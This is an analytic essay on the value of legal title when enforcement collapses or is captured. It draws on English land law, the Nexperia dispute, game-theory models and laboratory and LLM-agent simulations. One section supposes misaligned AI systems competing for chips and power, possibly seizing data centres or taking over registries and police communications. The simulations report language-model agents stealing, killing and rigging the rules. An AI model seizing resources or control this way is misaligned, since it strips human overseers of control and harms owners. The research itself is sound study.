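# What legal title is worth when the state's enforcement collapses or is captured

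## What a legal title depends on

A legal title is a right to an asset, such as land, a building or company shares, that courts and registers recognise regardless of who holds the asset. Most economic activity rests on the assumption that the person with the title also controls the asset. That assumption is usually sound in a settled country, but it fails in wars and revolutions, and when a state can no longer pay its police. People with valid titles then find strangers living in their houses. Lawyers and economists have long studied such failures, mostly without AI in mind. Their work now also bears on whether the legal protection humans could offer powerful AI systems would be worth having.

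### From the register to the locks

Suppose a company owns a data centre in England, and one morning another firm's guards keep its engineers out. The company's ownership then amounts to the ability to set off a chain of actions by other people, based on an entry in a register and ending with a locksmith opening the gate.

HM Land Registry keeps the register of who owns land in England and Wales. Under section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, a person who would not otherwise hold the legal estate acquires it by being registered as proprietor. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a forged transfer, where the estate still passes to the person on the register. The registry can correct mistakes, but according to Estates Gazette's *PP 2011/71* (2011), a note for property lawyers, it has less power to do so when a correction would harm a registered owner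 who is in possession. It then needs that owner's consent, unless the owner brought the mistake about by fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust to leave the entry alone. Whoever controls the register can therefore make someone an owner, and occupying the property can make a doubtful entry fairly safe. Wiping or editing the database would break the link between owners and their titles, though an edit would be harder to notice.

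Even if its entry in the register is intact, the company still has to sue. It needs an open court and a judge who will hear the case and find in its favour. The judge may be frightened, bribed, or recently appointed by the occupiers. A favourable judgment only settles who is entitled to the site, and the court must then order the occupier to leave by a certain date. Many occupiers leave at this stage because they expect officers to remove them if they stay, but an occupier who expects no officer to come can ignore the order.

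If the guards stay, the company obtains a writ ordering an enforcement officer to clear the premises, and the officer arrives with a locksmith. Under *Enforcement of Certain Writs and Warrants*, a schedule to the Courts Act 2003, every constable has a duty to help the officer on request. That duty also exists only on paper, so it works only while constables are paid, they outnumber the guards, and their commanders are not taking instructions from somebody else.

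Changing the locks would be enough to give an owner control of a house, but at a data centre it would give control of the building and perhaps not the machines. Anyone with the administrator passwords can run or erase the servers from another country, and the grid operator can cut the site's power. The enforcers, meaning whoever carries out a ruling by force or through control of a system, therefore include banks, registrars and system operators as well as police and bailiffs.

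Control over a company's systems also has limits, because the people on site can still hold its factories. In October 2025, during a dispute with its Chinese owner, Wingtech, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia stopped paying its staff in China and cut off their access to company systems, according to Caixin Global's *Netherlands Suspends Nexperia Asset Freeze After Talks With China* (2025). Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese arm responded by taking over the local operations and severing ties with the Dutch headquarters, and they kept the factories.

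### Title, possession and control

The same party normally has title, possession and control of an asset, but in these examples they are split between different parties. Title is the recognised right to the asset. Possession is physically holding or occupying it, with or without a right to it. Control is the ability to decide what is done with the asset and to keep others from deciding. In the data centre, the company has title, the guards have possession, and a third party who has the passwords may control the computing.

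A court can lawfully separate title from control. Since October 2025, an administrator appointed by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has held all but one of Nexperia's shares. In the questions and answers that accompany *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court denies that this is expropriation and says the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", the Wingtech subsidiary that already owned them. Yuching has merely lost its majority of votes while the proceedings last. The court left it one share so that it could attend the general meeting and see shareholder information.

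Economists have argued for decades about which of these to call a "property right". One school applies the term to any sufficiently secure hold on a resource. In 1977 Armen Alchian, one of its founders, defined a person's property rights by the probability that the person's decision about a resource will determine its use. Yoram Barzel separated "economic" rights, the ability to enjoy an asset, from "legal" rights, which the state assigns, and treated legal rights as a means to economic ones. Geoffrey Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, objects that a thief who manages to keep the loot would then have a substantial property right in it. He calls possession "property" only when it is backed by legal adjudication and enforcement, and he uses "possession" to include control. He treats property as a relation between people, and argues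 that exchanging it requires at least three parties: the two who trade and the state.

Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replied that both of his terms describe how people behave, without implying who deserves what. He added that neither kind of right is ever complete because of transaction costs, roughly the costs of defining and defending a claim. Barzel's side still uses its own terms. Pietri (2026), in *Property versus possession, ten years on*, searched 58 economics journals for signs that Hodgson's preferred word had caught on and found almost none.

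Some of this disagreement is about terminology, and a reader can translate one vocabulary into the other. Hodgson denies that translation would settle all of it, and two of his reasons matter for what a title is worth.

One benefit of legal title is access to credit. An owner can pledge a registered building for a loan because the lender trusts that a court would hand it over on default. A squatter has nothing comparable to pledge, however well guarded the building is. Part of a title's value is therefore separate from the use of the asset. That part presumably disappears early in a crisis, since a lender has to believe that everything the title depends on will keep working for years.

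The other reason is people's motive for obeying the law. Every link in the chain is a person doing what a document requires, and on Barzel's account people treat the law as one more cost or benefit. Hodgson thinks they often obey because they regard the authority as legitimate or the rule as right. He relies on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who surveyed several hundred people in Chicago and concluded that calculations of punishment and gain had relatively little effect on whether people complied. In another American sample, from 1975, 70% of adults agreed that a law "must always be obeyed". If people generally obey for these reasons, they will respect a title to some extent even where no officer is watching. But both surveys were of people living under working courts and police, so they cannot show how long the habit of obeying lasts after officials' wages stop.

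Hodgson also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most volunteers gave what they believed were painful or dangerous electric shocks because a man in the role of a scientist told them to. This kind of obedience can protect an owner, but it can also harm one, because an officer who clears buildings on a court's orders may keep doing so after somebody else has taken over the court.

### Collapse, capture and conflicting orders

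That last possibility, capture, differs from collapse, in which the state's enforcers stop acting on anyone's title. After Somalia's central government fell in 1991, the owner of a villa in Mogadishu could hold a valid deed and have no police to take it to. In a capture, the enforcers still act, but whoever has taken control of the state decides whose titles count. When Fidel Castro's government nationalised American-owned refineries and sugar mills in Cuba in 1960, state institutions continued to function and kept the old owners out.

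If the state's enforcement collapses, an owner may be able to keep their property with the help of hired guards and neighbours. If it is captured, those guards would be facing the police, and whoever controls the state can use a careful ownership register to find property to seize.

In a third case, enforcement has neither collapsed nor been captured, but two authorities, each with enforcers who still obey, issue conflicting orders about one asset. Nexperia is a current example. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan, in southern China, froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia (2026) said the frozen assets were stakes in Chinese subsidiaries and that its day-to-day operations were unaffected. The Dongguan court issued a further ruling on 2 November. Nine days later the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to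 use that ruling to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property. It also ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from its Dongguan lawsuit within seven days. In one, Wingtech demanded all the shares in Nexperia's Dutch operating company, free of charge, unless the Dutch investigation into the company ended.

According to Wingtech, most breaches of the Dutch order carry a penalty of €5 million each or €5 million a day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech responded that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

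Both courts are functioning, but each can enforce its orders only where its own officers and registers have authority. The Amsterdam court can transfer the votes in a Dutch company, but it cannot send a bailiff to a factory in China. Evertiq reports that, in the view of the officials the court put in charge of Nexperia, Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for the disrupted supply. The fines are some deterrent to a party with a lot to lose in Europe, but much less to one whose assets are mostly under the other court's jurisdiction.

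### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system would also have reason to want a data centre. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users do not want, needs chips, electricity and a way to pay for things, whatever its goals are. Human law now allots nearly all of these through titles to buildings, leases on servers, supply contracts and bank accounts.

Suppose that two or more such AI systems are competing for resources and power, and that humans can still favour one side. No such contest has taken place, and it may never. A system that could seize the data centres would not need a lease, but one facing a rival of about equal strength might do better with a lease that the bank, the grid operator and the police all honour, especially if they also turn the rival away. Humans could then offer recognised ownership, enforceable contracts, access to courts and protection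 by enforcers, and ask in return for restraint or for help against the other system. Proposals to give AI systems property rights rest partly on the same reasoning.

Hodgson complains that the economists he opposes define property so barely that the definition would apply to robots. The complaint has some force as a criticism of how economists describe people. For an AI system, though, the bare definition seems safer to plan with, because nobody can count on such a system to share the human respect for lawful authority. It might value a title only for improving its chance of keeping the chips running. In selling it a title, humans would be selling the future conduct of registrars, judges, constables and operators, which they can do only while those people are able to act and still answer to them. A contest between AI systems could end either condition. Fighting might bring down the banks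 and the grid, which would be a collapse. Or one system might come to run the registry and the police's communications, and then it would decide whose titles count.

Two questions follow. The first is what a title is worth when enforcement fails. That includes how much control its holder keeps and its residual value, meaning what the title can still bring through resale, compensation or return after control has gone. Owners, courts and markets have left plenty of evidence on this. The second is when an AI system would no longer have reason to accept an offer of legal services because human enforcers could no longer turn a title into control. There is no record of this, so any answer has to rely on the evidence for the first question.

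## Formal models of property without a state

Economists and biologists have built models of people, or animals, who want the same things and have no court or police to turn to. They look for an equilibrium, a situation where nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. These models can show what would be enough to keep people secure in what they hold, and how small a change would undo that security, although they cannot predict what will happen to a particular villa in Mogadishu.

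### Taking by strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein 2007) assumes about the worst conditions an owner could face. It ranks people by strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger person can take whatever a weaker one has. The weaker person sees that resistance is hopeless and gives way, so the stronger one loses nothing by taking. Nobody can form an alliance. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein 2024) retells the model and points out that people in it hold assets rather than own them.

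A "jungle equilibrium" is an allocation in which nobody would rather have something that a weaker person holds. It can be found by having the strongest person choose first, then the next strongest choose from what is left, and so on. Suppose a colonel, a sergeant and a clerk, in that order of strength, need one house each, and there are three: a villa, a flat and a hut. The colonel likes the flat best because it is near the barracks. The sergeant and the clerk both like the villa best and the flat next. Legally, the villa belongs to the clerk, the flat to the sergeant and the hut to the colonel. In the jungle equilibrium, the colonel takes the flat, the sergeant takes the villa and the clerk gets the hut.

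Nobody then both wants to evict someone else and is strong enough to do it, so the arrangement lasts. Richter and Rubinstein prove that it is the only equilibrium as long as nobody is indifferent between two houses. If everyone starts out homeless and seizes the best house they can, they reach this equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are people. It is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no reshuffle could make one of the three better off without making another worse off.

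With working courts, the clerk would keep the villa. The sergeant could not get it and would keep the flat, and the colonel would stay in the hut because he has nothing the others want. That outcome is also efficient, so enforcing the deeds in this example changes who gets what without adding efficiency. Rubinstein meant this partly to tease economists who praise markets for their efficiency. Without enforcement, the deed gives the clerk no control at all, while a higher place in the ranking could only have helped.

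The result holds only if people's wants are limited. If four people dividing a pie want, from strongest to weakest, 50%, 30%, 40% and 10% of it, the two strongest get what they want, the third gets the remaining 20% and the weakest gets nothing. If the strongest wanted the whole pie, he would take it. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limits by arguing that people can only consume so much, though they admit that a limited desire for wealth is not plausible.

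The ranking must also have no cycles. Richter and Rubinstein imagine three fighters who differ in agility, speed and strength, so that each beats one of the others and loses to the third. If all three want the same house, whoever holds it will face someone able to evict him, and no allocation lasts. Preferences about neighbours can have the same effect even when the ranking is clear. Suppose three people live in three houses around a circle, and each of the two stronger ones wants to be immediately clockwise of the other. The weakest always occupies one of those places, so someone stronger always wants to force a swap. Armed factions that care who holds the next hill presumably face the same instability.

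The most important gap for property is production. Piccione and Rubinstein's basic model covers the division of a fixed stock of existing goods. They sketch a version with production, but Piccione concedes that it is unclear how firms could operate where ownership is undefined, and that a strong person might seize inputs and use them wastefully. Neither version explains why the clerk would repair a roof that the sergeant can take from him. The economist John Umbeck used a similar premise about force to explain how miners divided the Californian gold fields, but in his account each miner had to consider the losses a fight would bring.

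### Respecting possession

Biologists put the harm from fighting at the centre of their models, because animals with dangerous weapons often settle disputes without using them. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed a contest between two equally matched opponents, each of whom can either fight (the "hawk" strategy) or make a show and back off if attacked (the "dove" strategy).

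Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −40. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 40, so they average −10. A hawk that meets a dove gets the whole 20 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves settle peacefully, each with an even chance of getting the prize, so they average 10. A player does better as a dove if everyone else plays hawk, and as a hawk if everyone else plays dove, so the population settles where half of all choices are hawk and both strategies average 5.

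Now suppose that one of the two is already in possession when they meet, and that each player is the possessor half the time. A player can now fight for what it holds and back off from what the other holds, a strategy biologists call "bourgeois". The table below shows the average payoff to the strategy on the left when it meets the strategy at the top.

| | Hawk | Dove | Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
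| Hawk | −10 | 20 | 5 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bourgeois | −5 | 15 | 10 |

Two bourgeois players never fight, and each wins half the time, for an average of 10. A hawk among them gets 20 when it is the possessor, because the other player yields. When it is the intruder, the possessor fights back and the hawk averages −10. The hawk therefore averages 5 overall and would do better by adopting the convention. Respect for possession doubles everyone's average payoff without anyone having to enforce it.

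For a prize *v* and an injury *c*, bourgeois players earn *v*/2 against each other. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a hawk's earnings against them as (3*v* − *c*)/4. The convention holds if *v*/2 is larger, which means *c* > *v*. This is because the two strategies differ only when the player is the intruder. Backing off then earns nothing, and fighting earns (*v* − *c*)/2, which is negative only if the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. If the prize in the example rises from 20 to 50, intruders will fight. A convention that protects parked bicycles might therefore not protect an oil terminal.

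By the arithmetic, any visible difference between the players would work as well as possession, and so would the reverse rule, under which the possessor gives way to whoever turns up. Yet *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) cites a survey of animal studies that found 84 species respecting possession and one following the reverse rule. One explanation is that under the reverse rule nobody would keep a thing long enough to benefit from it. Another is that possessors value what they have more than intruders do, perhaps because they have already done the work of settling in. In the paper's laboratory experiment, possession coordinated people playing the game better than arbitrary colour labels did, and it never led them to the reverse rule.

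In principle, a deed could serve as the signal, so that the person named on it fights and the other backs off. But Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, note that the classic model assumes both sides can tell with certainty who is the owner and who is the intruder. Physical possession fits this assumption because anyone standing at the gate can see who is inside. A deed would work the same way only if both sides saw it, believed it was genuine and current, and recognized the office that issued it.

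Mistakes about who the owner is can eliminate the benefit of the convention. With the numbers above, if in a quarter of meetings both players believe they are the owner and so fight, the average payoff falls from 10 to 5, which is what players earned without a convention. If this happens in more than a third of meetings, even a player who believes he is the owner does better to back off than to fight. Two rival registries in a divided country could easily cause that much confusion. Occupation is less likely to, because two people can seldom both believe that they are the one living in the house.

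A convention based on possession works against an owner who has lost possession. A family that returns to its villa with a valid deed counts as the intruder, and others expect the people who moved in during the fighting to resist.

The convention has a weakness that *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen 1987) calls the "desperado effect". The value of the prize and the loss from injury both depend on how everyone else behaves. Where all the good territories are taken, each one lasts for years and only holders can breed, an animal without a territory has almost no future to lose by fighting. Respect for possession also makes winning more valuable, because the winner can expect to be left in peace. In the example, an injured player loses 40 only if their prospects were worth 40. If a landless player's prospects are worth only 4, fighting for a prize of 20 is worth (20 − 4)/2,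 or 8, and the convention breaks down.

Grafen's examples also show when respect for ownership can survive. Speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight that vanish within hours, so a loser can soon find another. Deference to age can be stable because the young will one day be old, but deference to adult size offers the smallest animals no such prospect. Grafen also warns that an animal looking for the weakest holder will approach many territories and withdraw from most of them before it attacks, so an observer would record many intruders seeming to respect ownership. A quiet period after a state collapses might likewise mean that people are still looking for the weakest holders.

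### A strongest party that keeps the peace

In the hawk and dove game, players compete for a prize that nobody has to produce. Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) add production in *The Emergence of Enforcement* and ask how a first enforcer could appear among people who have only force.

In a simple model, a baron is stronger than a farmer, and each has 100, or 110 if both cooperate. They first choose whether to cooperate or arm. The choice is visible to everyone and final, so a person who cooperates cannot seize anything later. If the baron arms, he takes 80 from the farmer at a cost of 40, which leaves him with 100 + 80 − 40 = 140. That is more than the 110 he would get if both cooperated, so he arms. The farmer is left with 20, and neither gets the gains from cooperation.

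The cost of 40 does not match the formula Anderlini and colleagues give for their examples. Under that formula, taking 80 from someone who has stolen nothing costs 60, so the baron ends up with 120. He still prefers this to 110, so the argument holds.

A king who is stronger than both now enters the model. If the baron and the farmer cooperate, the king takes 40 from each and leaves each with 70. The baron could still arm himself and take 80 from the farmer, but the king would then do best to leave the farmer alone and take 120 from the baron. Anderlini and colleagues assume that stealing takes fewer resources when the victim has himself stolen, because loot is wealth that a thief can carry off again.

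The baron's payoff from arming is then 100 + 80 − 120, less what the robbery cost him. Anderlini and colleagues put that cost at 40 when they describe his decision and at 60 when they calculate his payoff. Arming therefore leaves him with 20 or 0, and cooperating gives him 70, so he cooperates in both cases.

The king has no interest in justice and has promised nothing, but he deters the baron by robbing whoever is easiest to rob. The farmer, who had 20 without a king, now has 70 and would have good reason to welcome him, much as villagers in eastern Congo might prefer one armed group that taxes them regularly to several that loot. The baron loses, since he had 120 or 140 before the king came. Collapse in this model means that the king disappears and the baron goes back to robbing the farmer. Replacing the king with an equally strong one would change nothing, because the new king would have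 the same reasons to allow no small thefts but his own. Capture would therefore leave production protected, but it would not protect anyone's title, because the king considers only who has been stealing and ignores who was entitled to what.

Anderlini and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for any ranking with one strongest person, provided that there are enough people. The strongest person, the king, takes a little from everyone, and all the others cooperate. Some of the conditions that sustain this equilibrium are fragile. The king is indifferent about whom he robs among people who have stolen nothing, so only custom or chance makes him spread the burden. The goods have to be storable, because nobody can take stolen food from a thief who has already eaten it. Anderlini and colleagues also leave out the possibility that a thief spends his loot on defences, which would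 make him harder for the king to punish.

The most serious difficulty is that the same people, with the same strengths, can also settle into general plunder. Suppose the king has thirteen barons, each with a farmer of his own, the cost is 60 as in the formula, and anyone who cooperates has 110 whatever the others do, as in the general version of the model. If all the barons plunder, each steals 80 from his farmer and gains 20. The king then does best by taking 120 in total from the barons, or about 9 from each, which leaves each baron with nearly 111. A baron who alone disarmed would be passed over by the king but would have only 110, so he keeps plundering.

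Suppose instead that all thirteen barons cooperate. The king then takes about 3 from each of his 26 subjects, and a cooperating baron has 107. A baron who armed alone would face the king, lose 120 and end up with nothing. So each baron cooperates or plunders depending on which he expects the others to do. The king cannot punish thirteen thieves as heavily as he can punish one. With these numbers he also has no reason to restore order, because by the formula he nets 45 from the plunderers and only 20 from peaceful subjects.

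Anderlini and colleagues find that how widely people plunder depends on the shape of the hierarchy. In a single chain of command, where everyone is either above or below everyone else, at most two people plunder in equilibrium. Plunder becomes general only when a ruler has many subordinates of about equal standing, each with his own people to rob. Provincial governors and regional army commanders often fit that description.

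### Law as a shared expectation

If the barons' expectations decide whether the king's force keeps order, expectations might keep order without a king. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) set out to show that they can in *What is Law?*. Their model has one seller and two buyers, and no one can compel anyone else. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to cheat by delivering something worthless, which saves the cost of delivering properly. Buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to deal with the seller for one period.

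Suppose the price is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a payment next period is worth nine-tenths of the same payment now. If a proper delivery costs 6, the seller makes 4 on each honest sale and saves 6 by cheating. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, which is less than the 6 saved by cheating, but a boycott by both costs 7.2. In general, with price *P*, discount factor *δ* and delivery cost *c*, one boycotter deters cheating if *c* is below *δP*/(1 + *δ*), here about 4.7, and two deter it if *c* is below 2*δP*/(1 + 2*δ*), here about 6.4. When *c* is between those figures, each buyer is protected only if the other would also join the boycott.

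The buyers therefore have to agree on what counts as cheating. This is hard because one may care about delivery dates and the other about packaging, and neither can fully see the other's reasons. Hadfield and Weingast propose an outside institution, such as a merchants' guild, village elders or a supreme court, that classifies conduct as wrongful or not by rules anyone can consult. The institution commands no force and only lets each buyer know what the other will regard as a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places where law seems to have worked without a central enforcer.

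A buyer can gain by giving up a purchase to punish a wrong done to somebody else. Suppose that a good delivery is worth 15 to her and that the seller can cheat her one time in five. Without protection she gains 2 per period on average, and with full protection she gains 5. If she joins a boycott, she gives up the 2 she would have made this period. If the boycott keeps the system going, she gains an extra 3 in every later period, which at this discount factor is worth 27 today. Joining is therefore in her interest even if the common rules cover only a small part of what she would call cheating, but only if she expects the other buyer to join as well. If each expects the other to keep buying, both do, because a boycott by one buyer achieves nothing.

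Enforcement here is a self-fulfilling expectation, and it can end with little warning. Suppose the seller begins to doubt whether the buyers will boycott. Cheating saves the seller 6, and the expected loss from it is 7.2 multiplied by the chance that each buyer will boycott. Delivering properly is therefore the better choice only while the seller puts that chance above five-sixths, or about 83%. As the seller's estimate slips from 100% to 85%, the seller goes on delivering properly and nobody sees any change, but a fall of a few more points makes cheating the better choice.

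Hadfield and Weingast's equilibrium depends on the belief that a buyer who fails to boycott no longer finds the rules worth supporting. After a single missed boycott, the other buyer therefore never boycotts again, and the seller can cheat at every opportunity. This gives a far-sighted seller another reason to cheat, and such a seller would start at a somewhat higher level of confidence than five-sixths. A long record of compliance is poor evidence that the system is safe, because compliance would look the same just above the threshold as far above it.

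Ambiguity about the rules could cause the same failure. If two courts issue conflicting orders, as in the Nexperia dispute, a buyer who does not join a boycott may have given up on law or may be following the other court. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that buyers who know such misunderstandings are possible would forgive a few missed boycotts, but they have not proved it, and they expect this tolerance to be limited.

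With the same price and delivery cost, a seller whose discount factor is below 0.75 would also cheat, because even a certain boycott by both buyers would lose the seller less than the 6 saved by not delivering. People who think they may be dead or in exile by next year discount the future far more steeply than that. A boycott also affects only those who want to keep trading. A militia that has taken a warehouse and means to live off its contents loses nothing when the neighbours refuse to do business with it.

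Rules enforced without a state need to serve only the people whose help is needed to punish violators. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, a peasant, whose participation is unnecessary. In equilibrium, the other two buyers can then maintain a legal order that does not treat cheating the peasant as a wrong. By the same reasoning, a community enforcing its own law would have little reason to honour the deeds of absent owners, who cannot help punish anyone.

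### Whether order needs a strongest party

The four models differ on where security comes from. In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, it comes from strength alone, and once people know the ranking, their expectations of each other add nothing. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, possession is peaceful between opponents of equal strength as long as both interpret the situation the same way. Anderlini and colleagues' model requires a king, though they allow that a group of leaders could take his place. The group's members would then have to coordinate, which is the problem Hadfield and Weingast start from.

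Hadfield and Weingast have argued elsewhere that most writing on the rule of law avoids the hard problem by assuming either a government able to punish or a natural taste for obeying. The objection to assuming a taste for obeying would also apply to Hodgson's appeal to people's respect for legitimate authority. According to the economics website Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast also argue that even a government cannot sustain law unless private people expect one another to help enforce it.

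Much of the dispute is about what makes the strongest party strong. Piccione and Rubinstein treat strength as a fixed trait. A real king's strength comes from soldiers who obey because each expects the others to obey and to punish anyone who refuses. If that is the source of strength, Hadfield and Weingast's account applies to kings as well as merchants, and a king can lose power as suddenly as a boycott can collapse once soldiers begin to doubt that the others will obey. The jungle model would better describe a party that could seize and hold things without needing anyone's obedience.

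A deed is worth nothing against someone who is strong in his own right. It can be worth a great deal when strength depends on whose side people expect others to take, because a public register is one way for them to know this in advance. Possession competes with the register for that role, and everyone can see it without a registrar.

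## Experiments and field studies where enforcement is weak

The formal models do not establish whether a real group would settle into peace or plunder, or how much a document would affect the outcome. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to collapse, so they have instead studied laboratory games in which stealing carries no penalty, simulated towns populated by language models, and places in Africa where courts work slowly, badly or only for some people.

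### Theft in the laboratory

In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), participants in a small economy could gain by specialising and trading, but anyone could also freely take other people's goods, and no outside party protected anyone. In some groups, people came to respect each other's holdings anyway. Members of these groups had organised themselves, worked out what they could earn from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would gain if the stealing stopped, and shown convincingly that they would keep their side of the bargain.

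Kimbrough and colleagues take this as support for David Hume's 1740 argument that property is a convention. Visible possession is enough to sustain such a convention in the hawk-dove game, but the laboratory groups also needed persuasion and something worth trading.

Some versions of the experiment also gave participants private ways to protect their goods, which made outcomes worse on average. Perhaps guarding used up effort, or perhaps it showed others that the person guarding expected theft. Hired guards seem a poor substitute for a police force for the group as a whole, even if they help the person who hires them. In another laboratory experiment without enforcement, participants who could form groups and pool their resources cooperated no more than those who could not, and may have fought more.

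Erik Kimbrough's follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (2011), compared people with simple software agents. He tuned the agents to match how people behave when an outside authority protects property, then used them to predict how people would behave without that protection. The prediction failed because people in five of six sessions invented "mutual taking", in which each party lets the other take his property, so that two takings add up to a trade. Once Kimbrough gave the agents the same option, they adopted it and matched the human results again. Any model of lawless behaviour, including those in the previous section, could fail in the same way if it leaves out an action that people would think of.

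Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, saw a similar change over time. Their participants had good and bad periods at different times from one another, and could give resources away, try to take them, or resist a taker at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking but later shifted to giving in the expectation of a return, which the instructions had not suggested.

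A period without enforcement may also do damage that lasts after enforcement returns. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson ran an experiment with three villages that had to build a trading network to import a good available only abroad. Participants with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at forming the personal relationships this trade depended on. Similarly, an owner who recovers a shop after a war might find that customers and suppliers no longer trust anyone enough for the shop to make money.

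These results are more encouraging than most accounts of lawlessness, probably in part because of the setting. Participants could count on the experimenter to pay them what they had earned, and none of them risked a home or a life. Someone who loses everything in one round of a game can usually play the next, so Grafen's "desperado effect" was unlikely to arise.

### Simulated towns of language models

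Since about 2023, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. They give a model a character, a memory and tools for acting in a simulated world, and call the result an agent.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five such towns for 15 days. Each began with ten agents in the same roles under the same rules, and only the model differed. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. Agents could vote on laws at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70% approval. They could also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. Each town had a constitution and a police station that accepted complaints, but by design the complaints had no effect.

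In the Grok town, violence broke out and all ten agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents all died too, but with little violence. All ten Gemini agents survived, amid fighting and the destruction of property. Three agents survived in the mixed town. The Claude town kept a stable government that worked by discussion. Outcomes under the same unenforced constitution thus ranged from orderly government to extinction. But Akkil and colleagues ran each town only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

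In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town and added enforcement. They used only Grok agents, because the Grok town had been the most violent, and ran the town 79 times across four preregistered studies. Every action could now become a signed entry in a shared record, which could later prove who had done what.

When nobody used the record to enforce the rules, agents committed as many crimes as they had without it. Crime stopped when the software checked each action and refused to carry out those that broke the rules. In its strict form, this check blocked all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs.

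Punishment after the fact worked less well. When victims could file a report from anywhere in town, 92% of reports were proved with the record, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. But a single agent, whose prompt had pushed it towards crime, committed between 86% and 100% of the offences and received 54 of the 57 sanctions without changing its behaviour. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders targeted the agents who had reported them.

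In the last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues came close to simulating capture. They divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the system that checked actions and judged complaints. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The written rules were the same throughout. When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

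The victims did not adapt to the dishonest host. They kept filing complaints that led nowhere, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have. People living under a captured court would presumably learn faster.

Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol they tested, all three designed its system of rules, and the agents had no way to attack it. The result is also difficult to apply to property, because nothing happens in the simulated town unless the software carries it out. Transfers of shares and bank balances are somewhat like this, but a militia can move into a villa without going through any software. A record that several parties check could therefore protect the register much better than it protects the house.

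Earlier simulations treated bad courts more simply. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulated a society with laws, judges and enforcers, and represented corruption as a chance that a judgment comes out differently. Such random errors can hurt either side in a dispute, whereas the dishonest host's errors all favoured the same side, which is closer to what happens when someone captures a court.

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether agents would submit to a ruler, as Thomas Hobbes thought people would to escape a war of all against all. Nine agents running GPT-3.5 each started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, rob, trade or donate. A robbery victim could resist, or concede and become the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection.

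In the four baseline runs, all the agents ended up under one ruler. Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39% of actions before that point and 4% after it. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%. Agents with a shorter memory of past fights took longer to submit, and those that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average.

The simulation's rules produced much of this result, so the figures support Hobbes less strongly than they appear to. Submission was permanent, and a leader who submitted brought all his subordinates along. The number of independent leaders could therefore fall but never rise, so the agents would reach a single ruler if they kept conceding for long enough. Subordinates could not resist a superior, so resisted robberies were bound to become rare. Hunger does not explain the early violence either. A harvest averaged half a unit of food per unit of land,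 so an agent that only farmed its ten units would grow about five times what it ate.

Strength mattered surprisingly little. Under Dai and colleagues' formula, an agent whose strength exceeded its opponent's by 0.4, a large gap in this population, would win only about 60% of fights. They saw a far larger effect when they restricted the model to its more probable responses, after which the agents did nothing except rob and resist.

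A general problem with experiments on AI agents is that whoever writes the prompt also decides what the agents care about. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews experiments in which models sustain norms, including norms about punishing violators. In one, Claude did somewhat better by punishing sparingly, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. But the agents had been told the payoffs, and sometimes the name of the game, which a model probably recognises from its training data. The review concludes that such experiments do not show which stakes a model brings with it.

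Models are also unreliable stand-ins for people. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a comparison with twenty human behaviour datasets, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. The economic simulations are small as well. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), they are often two-agent markets with fixed interaction rules.

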